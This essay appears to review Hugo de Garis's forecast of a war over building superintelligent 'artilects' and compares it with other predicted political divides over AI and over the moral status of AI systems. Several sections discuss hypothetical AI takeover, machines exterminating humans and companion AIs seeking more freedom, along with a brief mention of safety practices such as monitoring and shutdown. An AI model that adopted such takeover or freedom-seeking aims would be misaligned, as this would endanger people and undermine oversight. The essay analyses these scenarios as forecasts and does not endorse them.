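De Garis answers that merging would prevent the war only if everyone went from human to Cyborg to artilect at the same rate, which obviously won't happen. Rich countries could afford the change sooner than poor ones, and millions of people would find it repulsive. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, the interviewer Nikola Danaylov (2012) gives a later version of the forecast, in which a "sizable proportion" of humanity refuses to be "cyborged" and the Terrans fight both Cosmists and Cyborgs.

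The condition of equal speed is stricter than it needs to be. People learned to read, and later got electricity and telephones, at very different times without going to war over it. Peace seems to depend less on equal speed than on how large the gap becomes and whether the people behind can still catch up or defend themselves. History gives de Garis some support here, since European states with steamships and machine guns conquered many people who had neither. A gap between countries may therefore be more dangerous than a gap between neighbours, though a war over it would look more like an ordinary war of conquest than a conflict between followers of two philosophies.

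He also argues that the lack of a clear line between humans and Cyborgs would make the Terrans more afraid, because a Cyborg with a tiny implant would look like anyone else. He imagines the Terrans using brain scans to stop Cyborgs from leaving the planet. This is plausible, since people have often persecuted neighbours whom they suspected of being secret enemies. But a scan could only detect an implant, and the Terrans would still have to decide how much of one makes a person an enemy. Suspicion of this kind also leads more easily to purges and denunciations than to a war between two armies.

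De Garis is less sure here than elsewhere. He calls the possibility that everyone will choose to become a Cyborg "harder to judge" than the other ways of avoiding a war, and expects millions if not billions of people to experiment with becoming one. He thinks seeing real Cyborgs might frighten some Cosmists into becoming Terrans. If people can switch sides that easily, the two camps may not be very stable.

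### A few cubic centimetres

De Garis then tries to show by arithmetic that a Cyborg would soon be human in appearance only. A few cubic centimetres of molecular circuitry, which would fit with almost no enlargement of the skull, contain nearly 10^24 atoms. If each atom switched 10^15 times a second, the implant would match the 10^39 bits a second of his handheld artilect, which is 10^23 times his figure of 10^16 for the brain. De Garis says that a Terran would see such a person as an "artilect in human disguise".

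Much smaller implants would still leave the brain far behind, if his assumptions hold:

| Added circuitry | Atoms | Bits a second | Multiple of the brain's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few cubic centimetres | about 10^24 | 10^39 | 10^23 |
| One cubic millimetre | about 10^20 | 10^35 | 10^19 |
| A small grain of sugar | about 10^19 | 10^34 | 10^18 |
| Ten atoms | 10 | 10^16 | 1 |

De Garis says the sugar grain would have "trillions" of times the capacity of a human brain, but his own method gives a figure about a million times higher. He asks readers to picture a young mother who has such a grain added to her newborn's brain. The child would then spend only about a trillionth of its capacity on human thoughts, and de Garis says the mother would in effect have killed her baby.

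The last row of the table, which is not in his book, shows the flaw in the method. Ten atoms can hold only ten bits, and nobody supposes that they could think like a person, however fast they switched. The baby's fate doesn't follow from the numbers either, because an implant would crowd out the child only if it had purposes of its own, and counting atoms can't show whether it would. A fast implant that acted only on the brain's instructions would be more like a very good calculator than a second mind.

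Heat would also limit an implant inside the head. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. An implant that erased 10^39 bits a second would therefore give off at least 3 × 10^18 watts, more than fifteen times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His reversible computing would have to be almost perfect to avoid this. Without it, an implant that gave off 10 watts, about half as much as the brain, could erase at most 3 × 10^21 bits a second. This is still about 300,000 times his figure for the brain, although today's chips are nowhere near that efficient. So an implant might in principle still greatly outpace a brain, but by far less than the figure of 10^39 implies.

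The more serious problem is that de Garis's Terrans attack before artilects exist, so they would have to fight early Cyborgs. When a reader pressed him about Cyborgs, de Garis agreed that their human and artificial parts might contribute about equally during the transition, and that it would then be useful to distinguish a Cyborg from an artilect. A gradual merger could win people over during this same period.

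De Garis's best answer is that the Terrans would see where the process was leading. In the 2008 paper, he predicts that the growing presence of Cyborgs in daily life will bring the Terrans' first strike closer. It might, but the owners of household robots in his scenario can also see where things are leading, and they keep buying new models. His argument would be stronger if the first implants sold were already far more capable than a brain, because there would then be no gradual stage.

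### Doubts about a takeover

A machine or Cyborg could be much more intelligent than other people without ruling them. Blay Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, accused Moravec, de Garis and the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick of treating a possible takeover as inevitable. He pointed out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, and that gaining power over people would take a robot a great deal of effort. He saw no reason for a robot to make that effort unless a malevolent person had programmed it to. Chris Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, called the idea of a robot takeover "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously.

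*March of the Machines* (Warwick, 2004) attacked the sceptics and presented intelligent robots as a real threat. Warwick also took the Cyborg option more literally than most of its advocates. In 2002 he volunteered for an operation in which surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his arm.

Whitby's point about motives is good, and it applies to de Garis's mother and baby as well as to robots. It suggests a takeover is less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a war between people, which requires only that enough of them fear a takeover. De Garis's Terrans insist on zero risk, so hearing that a takeover is "not inevitable" wouldn't satisfy them.

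### Enhancement as medicine

In *Transhumanism*, Kris Notaro (2014) thinks people may get used to enhancement. They already change their brain chemistry with antidepressants, mood stabilisers and caffeine, and he suggests that most may come to see gene therapy for the mind, or a wireless link to a computer, as equally normal. Notaro worries that religious fundamentalists and people who reject modern technology will take de Garis's prediction seriously and rebel. He asks them to embrace technology instead, and asks its supporters not to start a war.

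Much of this appeals for peace without showing that peace will follow. The comparison with medicine is fair, though. In vitro fertilisation alarmed many people in the 1970s and is now routine in much of the world. De Garis himself expects parents to accept genetic changes that prevent disease, and thinks the state might make them compulsory. Some parents would then want children who were a little taller or cleverer. But he thinks a child with an IQ of 220, over 100 points above its parents, could barely talk with them, and that most people would therefore stay close to the present human range.

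Familiarity can reduce people's fear of a strange technology, but it is less likely to reduce their fear of being defeated by those who use it. Coffee gives the people who drink it no such power over others. If an implant gave its owner a decisive advantage in business or war, people without one would probably still fear it, even if many of their neighbours had one.

Notaro's claim about the majority is more important than he suggests, because the war de Garis predicts requires Terrans to control governments. If most voters had implants or wanted them, the remaining Terrans could still attack clinics and laboratories, but they would find it very hard to raise an army. War would then be unlikely even if millions of people refused to change, unless weapons became so powerful that a small group could kill billions.

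### Leaving Earth

Moravec's solution keeps people and machines separate and far apart. According to Finney's 1997 comparison of the two forecasts, Moravec expected this to bring temporary stability, with the machines leaving the Earth alone while their skills matured, but de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space.

There is a good case for Moravec's arrangement. Machines don't need the air, water and soil that people depend on Earth for, and in space they would have constant sunlight and asteroids full of metal. Two groups that want different places have at least one less reason to fight. De Garis himself suggested in 1989 that Cosmists might move to a distant planet.

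But the stability is temporary. If the Terrans believed that the machines would leave them alone only while the machines were too weak to do otherwise, they would have a strong reason to attack at once. Moravec's truce would then cause the preventive war it was supposed to avoid.

De Garis has his Terrans say that distance will not reduce their fear, because artilects could kill the colonists who built them and then come back for everyone else. This is true of artilects that hate people, but much less true of artilects that merely don't care about them, which he presents as an equal danger. He compares humans to a mosquito swatted on a forearm and ants trodden on during a walk in the forest. Those insects die because they are in the way, and indifferent artilects far from Earth would have little reason to come back to kill people.

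De Garis gives a reason the machines might never return. He speculates that artilects will rebuild themselves from components a million times smaller than molecules, perhaps in conditions like those inside a neutron star, and that such beings would find our slow, thin world uninteresting. This is guesswork, but so is the idea that they would come back to exterminate us. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who demanded zero risk, but it might satisfy people who had to weigh a small risk from distant machines against the certain horrors of a war.

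De Garis admits that a peaceful scenario, in which the Cosmists escape, build their artilects and watch them leave the solar system, "might just be the one that happens". But he thinks it unlikely, because billions of Terrans would be better at inventing things than one small colony. They could build a missile that accelerated harder than any human passenger could bear, so it would eventually catch the colonists.

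A Terran missile might reach the colonists too late to stop them from building an artilect. Suppose the colonists leave at a steady speed, and 20 years later the Terrans launch a missile that flies twice as fast. The missile needs another 20 years to catch up, so the colonists have 40 years to build an artilect before it arrives. Having more people helps the Terrans only if it shortens the chase. A Terran government that understood this would try to stop the ship from leaving, so the space option works best if the two sides have already agreed to part.

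### Implants and assistants in 2025 and 2026

Merging with machines can prevent a war only if it keeps pace with AI, and so far it hasn't. Elon Musk has suggested that people must merge with AI to avoid being overtaken by it, and his company Neuralink makes one of the best-known brain implants. Neuralink reported 12 people with its device in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. Other companies and universities have given similar devices to dozens of people. Even a hundredfold increase would produce only a few thousand Cyborgs among eight billion people.

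People with brain implants today are not Cyborgs in de Garis's sense either. Neuralink's early volunteers had been paralysed by injury or disease. Their implant picks up signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and a computer uses them to move a cursor. In 2024 the company reported that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second in a cursor test, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Well over 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulation implants, mostly to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. These send electrical pulses into the brain and add no reasoning power.

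These patients give Notaro some support, because they show that many people will accept brain implants as a treatment, but they are weak evidence about healthy people who want to outthink everyone else. Meanwhile, AI running in data centres has come to match experts at many intellectual tasks. Even in the radio summary of Kurzweil's forecast, computers surpass humans before the two merge. The dangerous period is the interval in between, when a superior machine would exist and nobody could yet merge with it.

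AI assistants have spread much faster than implants. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Goertzel has argued that people are already hybrids of human and machine, and that a caveman would be astonished by how closely we live with cars, air conditioners and phones. *Erewhon* makes a similar point with its example of a man with a spade. By this standard, somebody who consults an assistant before writing any letter or making any decision is well on the way to becoming a Cyborg.

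Heavy use of an AI assistant makes it harder to say where a person's own work ends. But de Garis's forecast depends on people disagreeing about whether to build artilects, not on their having different kinds of bodies, and someone can use an assistant all day and still want a ban on anything much more intelligent. The assistant also doesn't let its user keep up with the machines as Kurzweil hopes, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it overnight. Users have a reason to oppose the destruction of the systems they rely on, but they could still fight over whether anyone should build the next one.

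## Forecasts of a new political divide without a war

People who disagree about building more powerful machines can fight with votes, lawsuits and regulations. Several writers have forecast a lasting political division over technology that would split the existing parties. Unlike de Garis, most of them expect nothing worse than hard campaigning. They also disagree with him, and with each other, about what people will be arguing over.

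### Dynamists and stasists

Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) starts with the first 1995 episode of *Crossfire*, a CNN debate between left and right. The producers put the antitechnology activist Jeremy Rifkin on the left, and the conservative host Pat Buchanan on the right with a technology enthusiast. Rifkin and Buchanan agreed with each other throughout. Both feared what new technology would do to ordinary workers, and both wanted the government to bring back a more settled economy. Postrel starts with this episode because she thinks the producers were relying on an outdated view of political divisions.

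Her axis measures how people feel about a future that nobody controls. *Dynamists* welcome it. They think progress comes from many people trying things and copying what works, and they don't need to agree on where it leads. *Stasists* want somebody to settle the outcome in advance. Postrel divides them into reactionaries, who want stability and often admire village life, and technocrats, who like progress as long as experts plan it. The dynamist view draws on an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek, which *Progress and Its Enemies* summarises, that the knowledge needed to run a complex society is spread among too many people for any central authority to gather.

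The axis would separate conservatives who love markets from conservatives who love small towns, and it would split the left similarly. Postrel's many examples included a 1994 letter against a world trade agreement, signed by both the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly, and a 1998 vote by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, on whether to support lower immigration (the proposal lost, 60% to 40%). She predicted that such conflicts would increasingly define politics. Stasists would outnumber their opponents, but their alliances would keep breaking up because they couldn't agree on which fixed world they wanted.

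Postrel's stasists can use government agencies instead of an army. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration stopped most sales of silicone breast implants. Postrel says there was no scientific evidence that the implants caused serious disease, and that campaigners who disapproved of them had taken advantage of the agency's demand for proof of safety. Terrans could get nearly everything they want in the same way if a regulator required proof of safety before anyone trained a more powerful AI system, since de Garis thinks no builder could supply that proof. But a regulator has no authority over other countries, and in de Garis's story the serious trouble starts when some countries refuse the ban. Postrel was writing about American domestic politics and doesn't deal with that problem.

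Postrel's forecast has a mixed record. Trade did upset party alignments, and Donald Trump won the presidency promising tariffs, although Postrel had observed that protectionism always lost presidential campaigns. But the divide between left and right survived. In a 2012 column that TechFreedom reprinted, George Will identified the stasists with progressives and the dynamists with conservatives, which makes the new axis more or less the same as the old one. The columnist Ross Douthat stayed closer to Postrel's meaning when he called Elon Musk a dynamist, as she reports in *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done*. Musk later spent heavily to elect Trump, whose tariffs are a strongly stasist policy. Evidently, a person can have a clear position on Postrel's axis and still choose allies for other reasons.

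Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the axis explains quarrels about AI safety better than a divide between people who like technology and people who don't. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) points out that the safety advocates she knows are enthusiastic about most inventions. In her view, their taste for central control annoys their critics, as in proposals to license the training of powerful models or to keep the number of leading AI projects small. She shares some of that annoyance, but adds that a busy machine economy in which people were dead or powerless wouldn't be the open-ended future Postrel had in mind.

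Toner's point makes it hard to classify the Cosmists as stasists or dynamists. Terrans are stasists, at least on this question. Cosmists sound like dynamists, but dynamists rely on trial and error, which works only if somebody survives the error and learns from it. A person who would risk the whole species on a single experiment, for an outcome chosen beforehand, is not much like Postrel's tinkerers and entrepreneurs.

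### Hughes on the body, Fuller on risk

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes, who has led the World Transhumanist Association, proposed a political axis called *biopolitics* alongside the economic and cultural axes. It measures how far people think individuals should be free to change their own bodies and minds with technology. Transhumanists, who want to go beyond human limits, are at one end, and bioconservatives, whom Hughes also calls bioLuddites, are at the other because they want to protect human nature from such changes.

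Since the new axis is independent of the old ones, it should split every existing group. A Christian who considers the human form sacred may join an environmentalist who distrusts biotechnology companies. Such alliances had begun to form before Hughes wrote. According to Postrel, Rifkin rallied nearly two hundred religious leaders against gene patents in 1995, with Southern Baptists prominent among them. Transhumanists are divided too. Some are libertarians who want the state to keep out, while Hughes, a social democrat, wants it to check enhancements for safety and make them available to the poor. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* also treats transhumanism as a family of different ideologies.

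Hughes therefore predicts arguments in legislatures about access, safety and rights. His policy would also weaken one motive for war, because people have less reason to fear a neighbour's implant if they can get the same one. But it would not address fear of machines that have no human component. The Terrans fit the bioconservative end of his spectrum and the Cyborgs the opposite end, but the Cosmists have no obvious place on it, since someone can want to build an artilect from scratch without wanting to alter humans.

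Since 2004, American disputes about the body, such as those over abortion and vaccines, have mostly followed party lines instead of cutting across them. This is some evidence against Hughes's forecast, but few of the enhancements he had in mind are on sale yet.

Steve Fuller expects a political divide over willingness to take risks. Under the precautionary principle, people who want to introduce something that might be dangerous should first show that it is safe. The transhumanist philosopher Max More responded with a "proactionary" principle, under which people should also count the harm of going without an invention. *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), by Fuller and Veronika Lipińska, turns the two principles into political programmes. Fuller expects the left-right spectrum to rotate by ninety degrees. Traditionalists from the right and communitarians from the left would form a precautionary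 party, while libertarians and technocrats would come together on the proactionary side.

Fuller also calls the two sides "down-wingers" and "up-wingers". The terms come from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030, who published a manifesto for up-wingers in 1973.

Fuller and Postrel disagree about technocrats. Postrel counts them as opponents of an open future because they want to plan it, while Fuller counts them as supporters because they are willing to take risks for it. A government crash programme to build superintelligence would therefore be stasist on Postrel's axis, because it is centrally planned, but proactionary on Fuller's, because it is risky.

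De Garis's camps fit Fuller's axis better than either of the others. Terrans who insist on zero risk are at the precautionary extreme, and Cosmists are at the proactionary extreme. But Fuller accepts that bold experiments will hurt people and wants the state to compensate them. The state couldn't compensate an extinct species, so a moderate proactionary could side with the Terrans on artilects and against them on almost everything else.

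Dan Zimmer, a political scientist in this tradition, does fear mass killing. His *A New Political Compass* redefines "Up" and "Down" as two wings that both serve Life as a whole instead of humanity. Up-wingers think of Life as information to expand into space, and down-wingers think of it as a system of ecological relationships to keep in balance. Zimmer sees this division inside Trump's movement as well as on the left. He warns that people at either extreme already have the beginnings of a justification for killing on a scale worse than the genocides of the twentieth century. His evidence is about what these philosophies might excuse, and it falls well short of showing that anyone is organising to act on them.

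Zimmer's scheme also leaves out Terrans, who want to save humanity rather than the biosphere. The opposite of a Cosmist on his compass is someone who wants humanity to shrink or disappear for the planet's sake. He puts effective accelerationism and the Future of Life Institute on the same wing, although the institute organised a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems. The two may well share a hope about the distant future, but they currently want opposite legislation.

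### Faggella's nine boxes

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, tries to avoid that confusion by asking people both what future they hope for and how they want to get there. He explains the grid formed by these two questions in Koetsier's interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*.

| | 1. Preservation: create nothing beyond humanity | 2. Progression: enhance people and use strong AI as a tool | 3. Ascension: let greater minds succeed us |
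|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled**: strict national and international rules | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| **B. Collaborative**: treaties and shared institutions | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| **C. Open**: no regulation | C1 | C2 | C3 |

De Garis's Terrans belong in A1, which also bars brain-computer interfaces. The Cosmists belong in column 3, but the grid does not determine their row. Those who build artilects in a secret colony are closest to C3, since they accept no rules. Faggella puts himself in B3. He wants humanity to have what he calls a "worthy successor", but doubts that the first powerful system to come out of an arms race would be one, so he would be content to stay in B2 for a while. By de Garis's definition, Faggella is more or less a Cosmist, yet in the near term he wants much the same coordination as Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a computer scientist whom Faggella places in B2, worries about the destruction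 of humanity. A forecast that sorts people only by their final goal would count the two men as enemies, even though they would be allies for the next few years.

Faggella thinks the quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers", a common nickname for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, has become too "us versus them". He offers the grid as an aid to conversation and says that nobody should treat a box as a permanent identity. He also expects a "Political Singularity", which the podcast London Futurists defines as the moment when the general public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions. This is close to what de Garis wrote in 1989.

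When Faggella spoke to Koetsier after a 2024 conference in Panama, he didn't think that moment had come. Many of the business people he had talked to, including some with doctorates who worked close to AI, believed that in twenty years their children would be taking the grandchildren to the family lake house. He thought ChatGPT had been a small shock and that people would need a bigger one. In de Garis's forecast, an accident provides that shock. Neither man explains why a shock would make people care about the ultimate question instead of a more immediate one, such as who was liable for the damage.

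### A schism and a popular revolt

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the ultimate question already gets far too much attention. His 2023 essay for *The Economist*, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compares accelerationists and doomers to the two sides of a religious schism. He traces both to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, which predicted superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. One sect follows the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" contains the words "we believe" 113 times. The other descends from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who fears that superhuman AI will kill us.

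De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans fit the two sects fairly well, and "schism" is a good word for their split because both sides believe in artilects; only people who do would fight over them. But the boundary between the sides is not very secure, and Yudkowsky has been on both. Zimmer quotes an early remark of his that our only responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are, and Yudkowsky later became the best-known opponent of superintelligence.

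Farrell doesn't forecast violence. He complains of distraction, because questions about power and communities ended up on the fringe of the British government's 2023 AI summit, or even further out. He was right about the summit. But his comparison with religion can't show that the believers are wrong, and it is a little dated, because AI has advanced a lot since 2023 and the prospect of systems that surpass people is now a practical question too.

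In populist writing, the two sects become the elite and everyone else. Joe Allen, who has covered transhumanism for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, devotes much of *Countdown to Gigadeath* to the Artilect War. He calls de Garis's future the most gruesome of those proposed and also the most honest, because de Garis admits what the machines might do. In Allen's version, the Cosmists are a few "tech geeks" backed by the American and Chinese armed forces, and the people in danger are "legacy humans" who never asked for any of it. He imagines a Terran victory, unflatteringly, as a return to drumming in the forest. He places himself somewhere between the true believers in superhuman AI and the doubters, and he thinks an ordinary nuclear war may well come first.

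Allen changes de Garis's forecast more than he seems to. His enemy is a class of people with money and power, most of whom probably don't share the Cosmists' belief about the value of artilects. This makes the story much more useful in politics, because voters can recognise a billionaire more easily than a Cosmist. It also makes the quarrel more ordinary, since parties have long campaigned against the rich without starting a war that kills billions. Allen ends by jokingly telling readers to keep their powder dry and turn off their smartphones.

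Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) develops the same theme with less science fiction. Bannon tells the magazine that AI is "the central issue of our time" and asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will run the country. The "AI war" in the article consists of elections and arguments about electricity, jobs and demons. Its writer, who builds AI tools for a living, thinks all these disputes are really about whether power will be concentrated or dispersed. He opposes the largest AI companies, as Bannon does, but he wants powerful AI models on everybody's laptop, which would horrify any Terran.

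### The missing quadrant

A person may also reject the belief that both sects share. In a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as laws, habits and organisations, that slow the transformation down.

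Technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, are at the top left. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who differ mainly in wanting to slow the technology down. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want to limit AI to fit them. The three researchers place themselves at the top right, where they see few others. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society.

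Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials take years no matter what AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but ask whether AI and better rules could make them faster.

Cosmists and Terrans are both in the top left quadrant of this chart. The forecast of a preventive war requires this, because such a war needs a deadline, and for the Terrans that deadline is the first artilect. If AI's power instead has to pass through thousands of hospitals, courts and ministries, people will make thousands of smaller decisions about it and can reverse some of them, so no single date would be worth a war.

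If the researchers are right about the bottlenecks, that is a serious reason to doubt the forecast. They argue partly that AI still does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with answers that are easy to check. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests because such results can go out of date within months. The clinical trials would remain slow even if the agents improved. But an army can adopt a new weapon without waiting for most of the institutions that delay a new drug. Terrans would also act on what they believed, so even a mistaken belief in a deadline could start a war.

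Other critics also see similarities between the two camps. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species. The British magazine Prospect repeats an argument by the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace doomers and accelerationists to the same set of ideas about transcending human limits. The magazine adds that both groups neglect the harm that biased systems do now.

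People also have motives that charts of opinions don't show. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes competing factions, some driven by hope of revenue and others by national security, and warns that their language often conceals these motives.

### Five people

Suppose five people disagree about how powerful AI will be, whether that is good, and what governments should do.

- Anna expects superintelligence to remake the world, would be glad for it to succeed humanity, and wants no regulation.
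- Ben agrees with her about its power and about the succession, but wants treaties to slow the work down until people know how to do it well.
- Clara also expects superintelligence to remake the world. She thinks it would kill everyone and wants a worldwide ban.
- David thinks AI will change a great deal, slowly, as a useful tool. He wants international cooperation on safety and better institutions, with no limit on how capable the systems may be.
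- Ella thinks AI is overrated and mostly bad for workers. She wants strict limits on its use, and would happily see the whole project stopped.

Ella has a real counterpart in the political left, which *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes as having persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once.

| Scheme | Anna | Ben | Clara | David | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
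| De Garis | Cosmist | Cosmist | Terran | No place | No place |
| Postrel | Dynamist | Stasist | Stasist | Mostly dynamist | Stasist |
| Hughes | Transhumanist | Transhumanist | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fuller | Proactionary | In between | Precautionary | Leans proactionary | Precautionary |
| Faggella | C3 | B3 | A1 | B2 | A1 |
| Farrell | Accelerationist | A bit of both | Doomer | Outside | Outside |
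| Allen | Believer | Believer | Believer | In between | Doubter |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Top left | Top left | Top left | Top right | Bottom right |

Some of these placements are debatable, but the pattern is fairly clear. Postrel's axis puts Ben with Clara, although he hopes for what she dreads. Hughes's axis has no clear place for three of the five, because their opinions about AI don't show what they think about altering people. Allen's scale, which runs from believers to doubters, measures only how powerful they think AI will be.

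Adding a second axis helps if it is the right one. Faggella's grid separates Anna, Ben, Clara and David, but it puts Clara and Ella in the same box because it leaves out whether people think superintelligence is possible. The chart by Kapoor and colleagues separates Clara from Ella but not from Anna. Used together, the grid and the chart separate all five people. A single line can't do this without distortion, because Anna and Clara agree completely about AI's power but hold opposite views of its value.

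A more informative chart isn't necessarily a better forecast, because a referendum on a ban would put Clara and Ella on the same side whatever their reasons. De Garis could argue that the choice of whether to build artilects will eventually force everyone into two camps in the same way. But Clara and Ella would be unreliable allies in a war. A law that capped the power of new AI systems but let companies replace workers with existing ones would satisfy Clara and infuriate Ella. Ella would be satisfied by a law that protected jobs but let the laboratories carry on, which would infuriate Clara. A government that wanted to avoid a fight could therefore win over either of them without settling which species should be dominant.

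## Forecasts of a divide over the moral status of AI systems

Some writers expect the quarrel over whether AI systems can suffer to be more bitter than the one over whether to build superintelligence. The two questions are separate, so a person's view on one doesn't determine their view on the other. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence might also talk every evening to a chatbot they regard as a friend, and protest when its maker shuts it down. An engineer who wants superintelligence as soon as possible might think the same chatbot has no feelings.

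That quarrel would produce different alliances from de Garis's war:

| | Wants superintelligence | Opposes building it |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks AI systems may deserve rights** | A successionist who sees the machines as humanity's heirs | A chatbot's devoted user who fears anything much more powerful |
| **Thinks AI systems are only tools** | An executive who hopes to own millions of AI workers | A Terran who would happily switch every machine off |

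De Garis forecasts a conflict between the people in the left-hand column and those in the right. A fight over AI rights would divide them by row instead, so the executive and the Terran would be allies.

Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, holds a view close to the Terran's in this table. Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) quotes him as saying that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". The builders disagree among themselves. The AI company Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

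### Birch, Caviola and 67 experts

Jonathan Birch studies sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. In a Guardian interview reported by Futurism, he predicted "subcultures that view each other as making huge mistakes". He feared "huge social ruptures", in which one side would accuse the other of cruelly exploiting AI, and the other would reply that its accusers were deluding themselves. Birch gives no timetable or death toll, and a "rupture" could mean anything from a family argument to a riot, so his warning is much harder to test than de Garis's.

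In *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?*, Lucius Caviola firmly predicts only that people will disagree a lot. He thinks a civil war over AI rights is very unlikely, but he finds the comparison with the American Civil War disturbing. Southern slave owners stood to lose much of their wealth, and black voters would become the majority in some states. Rights for AI systems could likewise transfer money and votes.

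He also imagines that the United States slows its own progress by granting its AI systems rights, and that it then considers attacking China while still ahead. This would be a preventive war, though motivated more by fear of another country than by fear of the machines. The summary of his revised version, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, lists milder dangers: political polarisation, unstable regulation and geopolitical tension.

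In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad tried to quantify this prospect. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, that it would exist by 2040, and that ten years had then passed.

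| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who want to give them basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who want to give them civil rights, such as owning themselves | 30% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

The 50 people who answered the question about political contention disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers spanning almost 59 percentage points. Their median answer was 37.5%, and the group's median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would exist by 2040 was 40%. Multiplying the two medians gives 15%, which is only a rough figure but suggests that the group did not think such a conflict likely by mid-century.

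Most respondents also had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety, so 15% may be too high. But the estimate leaves out disputes over systems that only seem conscious. Undark's *A Culture War is Brewing Over Moral Concern for AI* (2025) argues that the appearance of consciousness would be enough to split society.

The survey also suggests that people who worry about AI suffering and people who worry about human extinction could work together for a while. Respondents gave a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 thought it a bad idea. Caviola suggests that the two groups could campaign together for a slowdown. They would find it harder to agree about existing systems, because the usual ways of keeping an AI system safe include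 monitoring it, altering it and shutting it down.

### From affection to politics

Caviola's argument begins with AI companions, which he expects to be excellent listeners and always available. He expects some of them to ask for more freedom. People who love their AI companions may then conclude that the companions have feelings and need protection.

The experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* are a serious objection to these forecasts. The 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function, and on average they still thought these systems would have very little consciousness. But imagining such a companion for a few minutes is very different from living with one for years, and people may care how an AI is treated without believing it is conscious. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* describes research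 by Caviola and colleagues in which people refused to harm an AI in economic games even though they believed it wasn't conscious.

That reluctance might not extend far beyond the companions. Caviola compares them with pets, whose owners mostly tolerate factory farming. People might insist that the AI they talk to be treated kindly but ignore millions of others that process invoices.

Scientists can't currently settle the matter. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we don't know what consciousness is, which entities have it, or how to test for it. Asking an AI system whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because a company can train it to say yes or no. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey expected 14% of sociable AI systems to claim experiences they didn't have, and 11.5% of digital minds to deny experiences they did have.

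People don't have to fight over a question they can't settle. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that the disagreement could be deep and proposes public deliberation to find policies that people can support for different reasons. For example, a ban on chatbots that beg users not to leave might suit both people who think the begging is sincere and people who think it is a sales trick. Americans have also argued about the moral status of embryos for decades without a civil war. Caviola replies that convictions about AI could be much stronger, because many people would have more at stake and the issue would feel less abstract to them.

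Financial incentives could strengthen both sides. Caviola argues that companies stand to gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers and would lose that if the workers owned themselves. A company that sells AI companions, however, profits when customers think the product cares about them, and those customers may pay extra for one that seems well treated. One objection is that such a company can make its companions look happy at little cost, which would calm most customers, while ignoring the systems nobody sees.

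Some firms might even want a limited kind of personhood for AI systems. Brakel warns that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks the company wouldn't take itself, then let the entity fail if things went wrong. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. Businesses could lobby for this form of company without caring whether the agent suffers.

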